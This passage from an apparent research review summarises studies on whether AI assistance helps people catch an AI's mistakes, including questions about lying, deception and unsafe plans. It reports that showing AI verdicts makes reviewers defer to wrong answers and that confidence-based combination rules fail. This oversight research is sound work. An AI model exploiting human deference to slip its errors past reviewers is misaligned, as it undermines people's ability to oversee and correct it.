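Most of these experiments measure whether help makes people more accurate overall. For oversight, their accuracy when the AI is wrong matters more, because a person can score better just by accepting the AI's right answers more often, without correcting any of its mistakes. Three studies report accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. Rishub Jain led or co-led all three, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

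Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had people check 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written, with the help of an AI that searched the web. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and a majority vote of several people judged 80.6% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using people's judgments for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

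The team then gave different groups different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. People who saw its reasoning and its verdict scored 84 to 86% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. People who saw only the search results and the quotations the AI had selected improved from 71.3% to 79.3% when its hidden verdict was right. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, slightly above the 61.5% of unaided people. Combining this group's majority votes with the AI's verdicts raised the score to 91.3%.

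People can check quotations from web pages, so this agrees well with Fok and Weld. Leaving out the verdict also forces people to reach their own. But after more practice, people working individually without help judged 82.7% of the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them worse overall.

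*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested AI help with reading, science, reasoning and detecting deception. On questions where the model GPT-5-mini was unsure, people saw its two most likely answers with a reason for each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. About two thirds of the gain came from questions the model had got right, though these were less than 40% of the total. The improvement on questions it had got wrong was not statistically significant. Splitting questions into parts and having people answer those the model was unsure of helped with reading and fact-finding but not at all with detecting deception. The parts were probably about the content of a conversation rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

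The largest study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), covers 35,613 judgements by 416 people on 3,957 questions about subjects such as unsafe plans, lying, bias and factual errors. Groups of three people reached 62.5% accuracy by vote, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet reached 65.3%. The groups and Claude often failed on different questions, so someone who always knew which to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time.

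AI help removed much of this advantage. In one arrangement, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason but no indication of Sonnet's confidence. The groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right. They lost about 220 correct answers on the first set and gained about 190 on the second, so overall accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%. Including the correct answer in the list didn't help much either. On the questions about lying, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another option was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time.

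In another arrangement, Gemini split the task into parts and people filled in or edited the answers. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Gemini had usually filled in the answers already, so people mostly reviewed them. People also caught fewer unsafe plans with either kind of help (81.2% and 84.9%) than without it (89.7%).

| Help | Questions on which people got it | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
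|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence without a verdict (Jain and colleagues) | Those the AI was unsure about | +8.0 points | +2.5 points, not significant |
| Two likeliest answers with reasons (Xu and colleagues) | Those the AI was unsure about | +17.4 points | +5.3 points, not significant |
| Up to three answers with reasons (Shi and colleagues) | All | +7.3 points | −16.1 points |
| Task split into parts (Shi and colleagues) | All | +11.5 points | −14.4 points |

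Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups of people may account for some of the drop. The assistants also couldn't search the web, which probably made them worse at factual questions. But the drop is large and similar for two models and two kinds of help, so the help probably contributed to it. The raters were online workers, and specialists might defer less.

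Choosing afterwards between the person's answer and the AI's didn't recover the lost corrections. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and kinds of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination in hindsight, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. The rules relied on confidence, but neither the models nor the people were reliably less confident when they were wrong.

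Shi and colleagues recommend trying evidence without a verdict on their tasks, and asking people for their own judgement before they see the AI's. The third apartment experiment gives the second method some support, since people who estimated each apartment's price first weren't harmed by seeing inside the model. Both methods need testing on answers that an AI gets confidently wrong. Jain and colleagues showed people evidence mainly where the AI was unsure. A system that consulted people only in such cases would never show them a confident error, such as KataGo's misjudgement of a ring.
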